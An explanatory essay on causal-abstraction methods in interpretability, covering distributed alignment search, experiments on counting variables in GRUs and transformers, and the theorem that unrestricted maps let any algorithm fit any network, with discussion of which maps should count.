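A trained network usually spreads a variable over many neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons represents a number and their difference represents something else. Their values are (3, 1) in one run and (4, 4) in another. To copy only the number from the second run into the first, we replace the first run's sum, 4, with the second run's sum, 8, and keep the first run's difference, 2. The new state is (5, 3). Copying only the first neuron's value would give (4, 1), which changes the difference as well as the sum.

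Distributed alignment search looks for the directions to copy when researchers don't know them in advance. It rotates the activations from two runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

new h = Q⁻¹((1 − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source).

Q is the rotation, and D selects the coordinates to copy from the source run to the target run. The rest of the network then processes the new activation. Training adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, to make the network's output match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs of runs on which the two match. Researchers choose the algorithm and the number of coordinates to copy.

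Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used this method in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* to look for numbers in networks that had never received number labels. Each network was given 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, after which it had to produce one response token for each demonstration token and stop. The networks reached more than 99 per cent accuracy before the tests.

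Some of the networks were GRUs, which read one token at a time and update a single state vector. Grant and colleagues compared the GRUs' states with two programs. The up-down program keeps a phase variable, which records whether the responses have begun, and a single count that rises with each demonstration and falls with each response. The up-up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

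In one test of the up-down program, a network has seen one demonstration and given one response, so it is about to stop. The researchers replace its count with the count from a run that has just seen three demonstrations. If the program describes the network correctly, the network should give three more responses and then stop. A trial counts as correct only if the network's output matches the program's prediction on every token that the program determines.

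| variable in the GRU | accuracy with a rotation | accuracy with a more flexible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| single count (up-down) | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| phase (up-down) | 93.7% | 98.8% |
| count of demonstrations (up-up) | 48.1% | 91.7% |
| count of responses (up-up) | 41.7% | 92.2% |

With rotations, the results clearly favour the up-down program. General linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the activation space, fit both programs well, perhaps because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts. But even with general linear maps, accuracy in these GRUs reached only 72.2 per cent for a program that moves along a fixed interval in steps of varying size.

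The count is not fully discrete, even though the task uses only whole numbers. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, so Grant and colleagues call the variable "graded" and "symbol-like". They note that the networks had more practice with small numbers, which may explain some of the errors. The swapped values came from real runs, so the test doesn't show how the network treats states between 3 and 4. Moving the count from 3 to 4 in small steps, as in the experiments on stable regions, would show whether there is a sharp boundary.

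Small transformers learned the same task in a different way. In one two-layer type, copying a single count succeeded in only 12.7 per cent of trials. The transformers seem to recalculate the count at each step, in part by treating each demonstration as +1 and each response as −1. Copying these values succeeded in 80 per cent of trials. When only rotations were allowed, the test therefore found different variables in networks that answered equally well.

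### When any algorithm fits any network

The flexible linear maps in the GRU experiment point to a larger problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map within each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
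- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from runs on actual inputs. It holds, roughly, because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can treat that activation as an ID number for the input. Swapping part of the state then produces a combination of two ID numbers, and the map can send each combination to an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists.

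Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge exceptions. For example, some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest score, whatever the activation. Two inputs could also get the same activation because computers have finite precision, although they cite evidence that real models come close to giving every input a distinct activation.

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality arguments about rocks and walls. Chalmers' conditions don't rule out this version, because the maps provide separate parts and predict the effects of changing them.

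Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find such maps, first in small networks for the task of comparing two pairs. Accuracy for the variables that record whether a pair matches fell sharply in the third layer when the map was a rotation, but was close to perfect in every layer when the map was a reversible neural network. A complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even when the small network was untrained.

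Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible network as the map, the researchers matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them after training, with lower accuracy.

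These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. However, for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the reversible network was too small to find a suitable map.

A map can even include a variable that no single component computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with one component that checks whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither component checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two components agree. A map can therefore use their agreement as the variable for whether the second pair matches. However, to change the result for the first pair without affecting this variable, researchers have to replace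 the rules of both components.

A successful match also doesn't settle how the network represents the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can connect the same network and algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

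### Which maps should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, including rotations. The reason is mechanical: a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can extract a linear feature in one step. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. But rotations sometimes did better on the task than the model itself, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even these maps may partly learn the task.

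Linear maps could also miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but they knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a nonlinear causal variable.

Rotations can also find false variables. Suppose one neuron, c, controls the output and another, d, has no effect on it. In the target run, (c, d) is (0, −1), and in the source run it is (0, 1). Copying d from the source run to the target run doesn't change the output. But if we copy the coordinate along the direction halfway between c and d, the target state becomes (1, 0). The output changes because c is now 1, although c was 0 in both runs. This makes the information in d appear to have caused the change. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses a similar example, with a direction at 45 degrees to both an inert neuron and a causal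 one, to show that even rotations can fit spurious features.

A more general approach is to penalise maps for their complexity, by adding the bits needed to describe a map to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 angles, which take 1,920 bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table with a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 1,000 target inputs and 1,000 source inputs takes a million bits, so it would have to be far more accurate to get a lower total. Researchers have trained probes to minimise a description length of this kind, but Sutter and colleagues say that work on probes never settled how to balance complexity against accuracy. The number of bits also depends on the code used to describe maps, and a code built around reversible networks would describe those maps in few bits.

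A map must also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the Pythia experiments, the complex maps worked on new sentences with the same names but failed on sentences with different names. They had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for word order.

Geiger and colleagues accept a match under any map as an implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives researchers a way to control the network. They expect a good explanation to also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would do on altered versions of a task.

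Generalisation can also help us decide what an imperfect category is. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. Its category could be "same", with one mistake, or "same, or this particular pair", with none. The second description fits the known cases better, but the first may predict new ones better. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we are willing to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

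### Does choosing a restriction bring the interpreter back?

Researchers choose the restriction, and Geiger and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. Lerchner could argue that the researchers are then acting as the mapmaker, because they decide which maps are allowed.

Researchers have to choose the restriction, as they choose the method for any measurement, but their choice doesn't determine the result. When only rotations were allowed, the single count passed the test in the GRUs and failed it in the transformers, and only the networks differed.

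The problem is more serious when two reasonable restrictions give different answers. Tests restricted to rotations suggest that the GRU keeps one count, while tests that allow general linear maps are also consistent with two. Researchers could look at which combinations of neurons the GRU uses to update its state, and this might favour one description. If it didn't, both could be correct, and the choice would depend on what the researchers wanted to explain.

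The choice of output has a similar effect. In the up-down program, dividing the count into "zero" and "more than zero" is enough to determine whether to stop at a given step, but this partition isn't closed during the responses, because 1 moves to 0 while 2 moves to 1. Dividing the count into odd and even is closed, because each response switches one to the other, but it doesn't predict when the program will stop. A partition that predicts this at every step has to keep every count separate. Once a researcher has chosen to ask when the program stops, the program's rules determine which counts can share a category.
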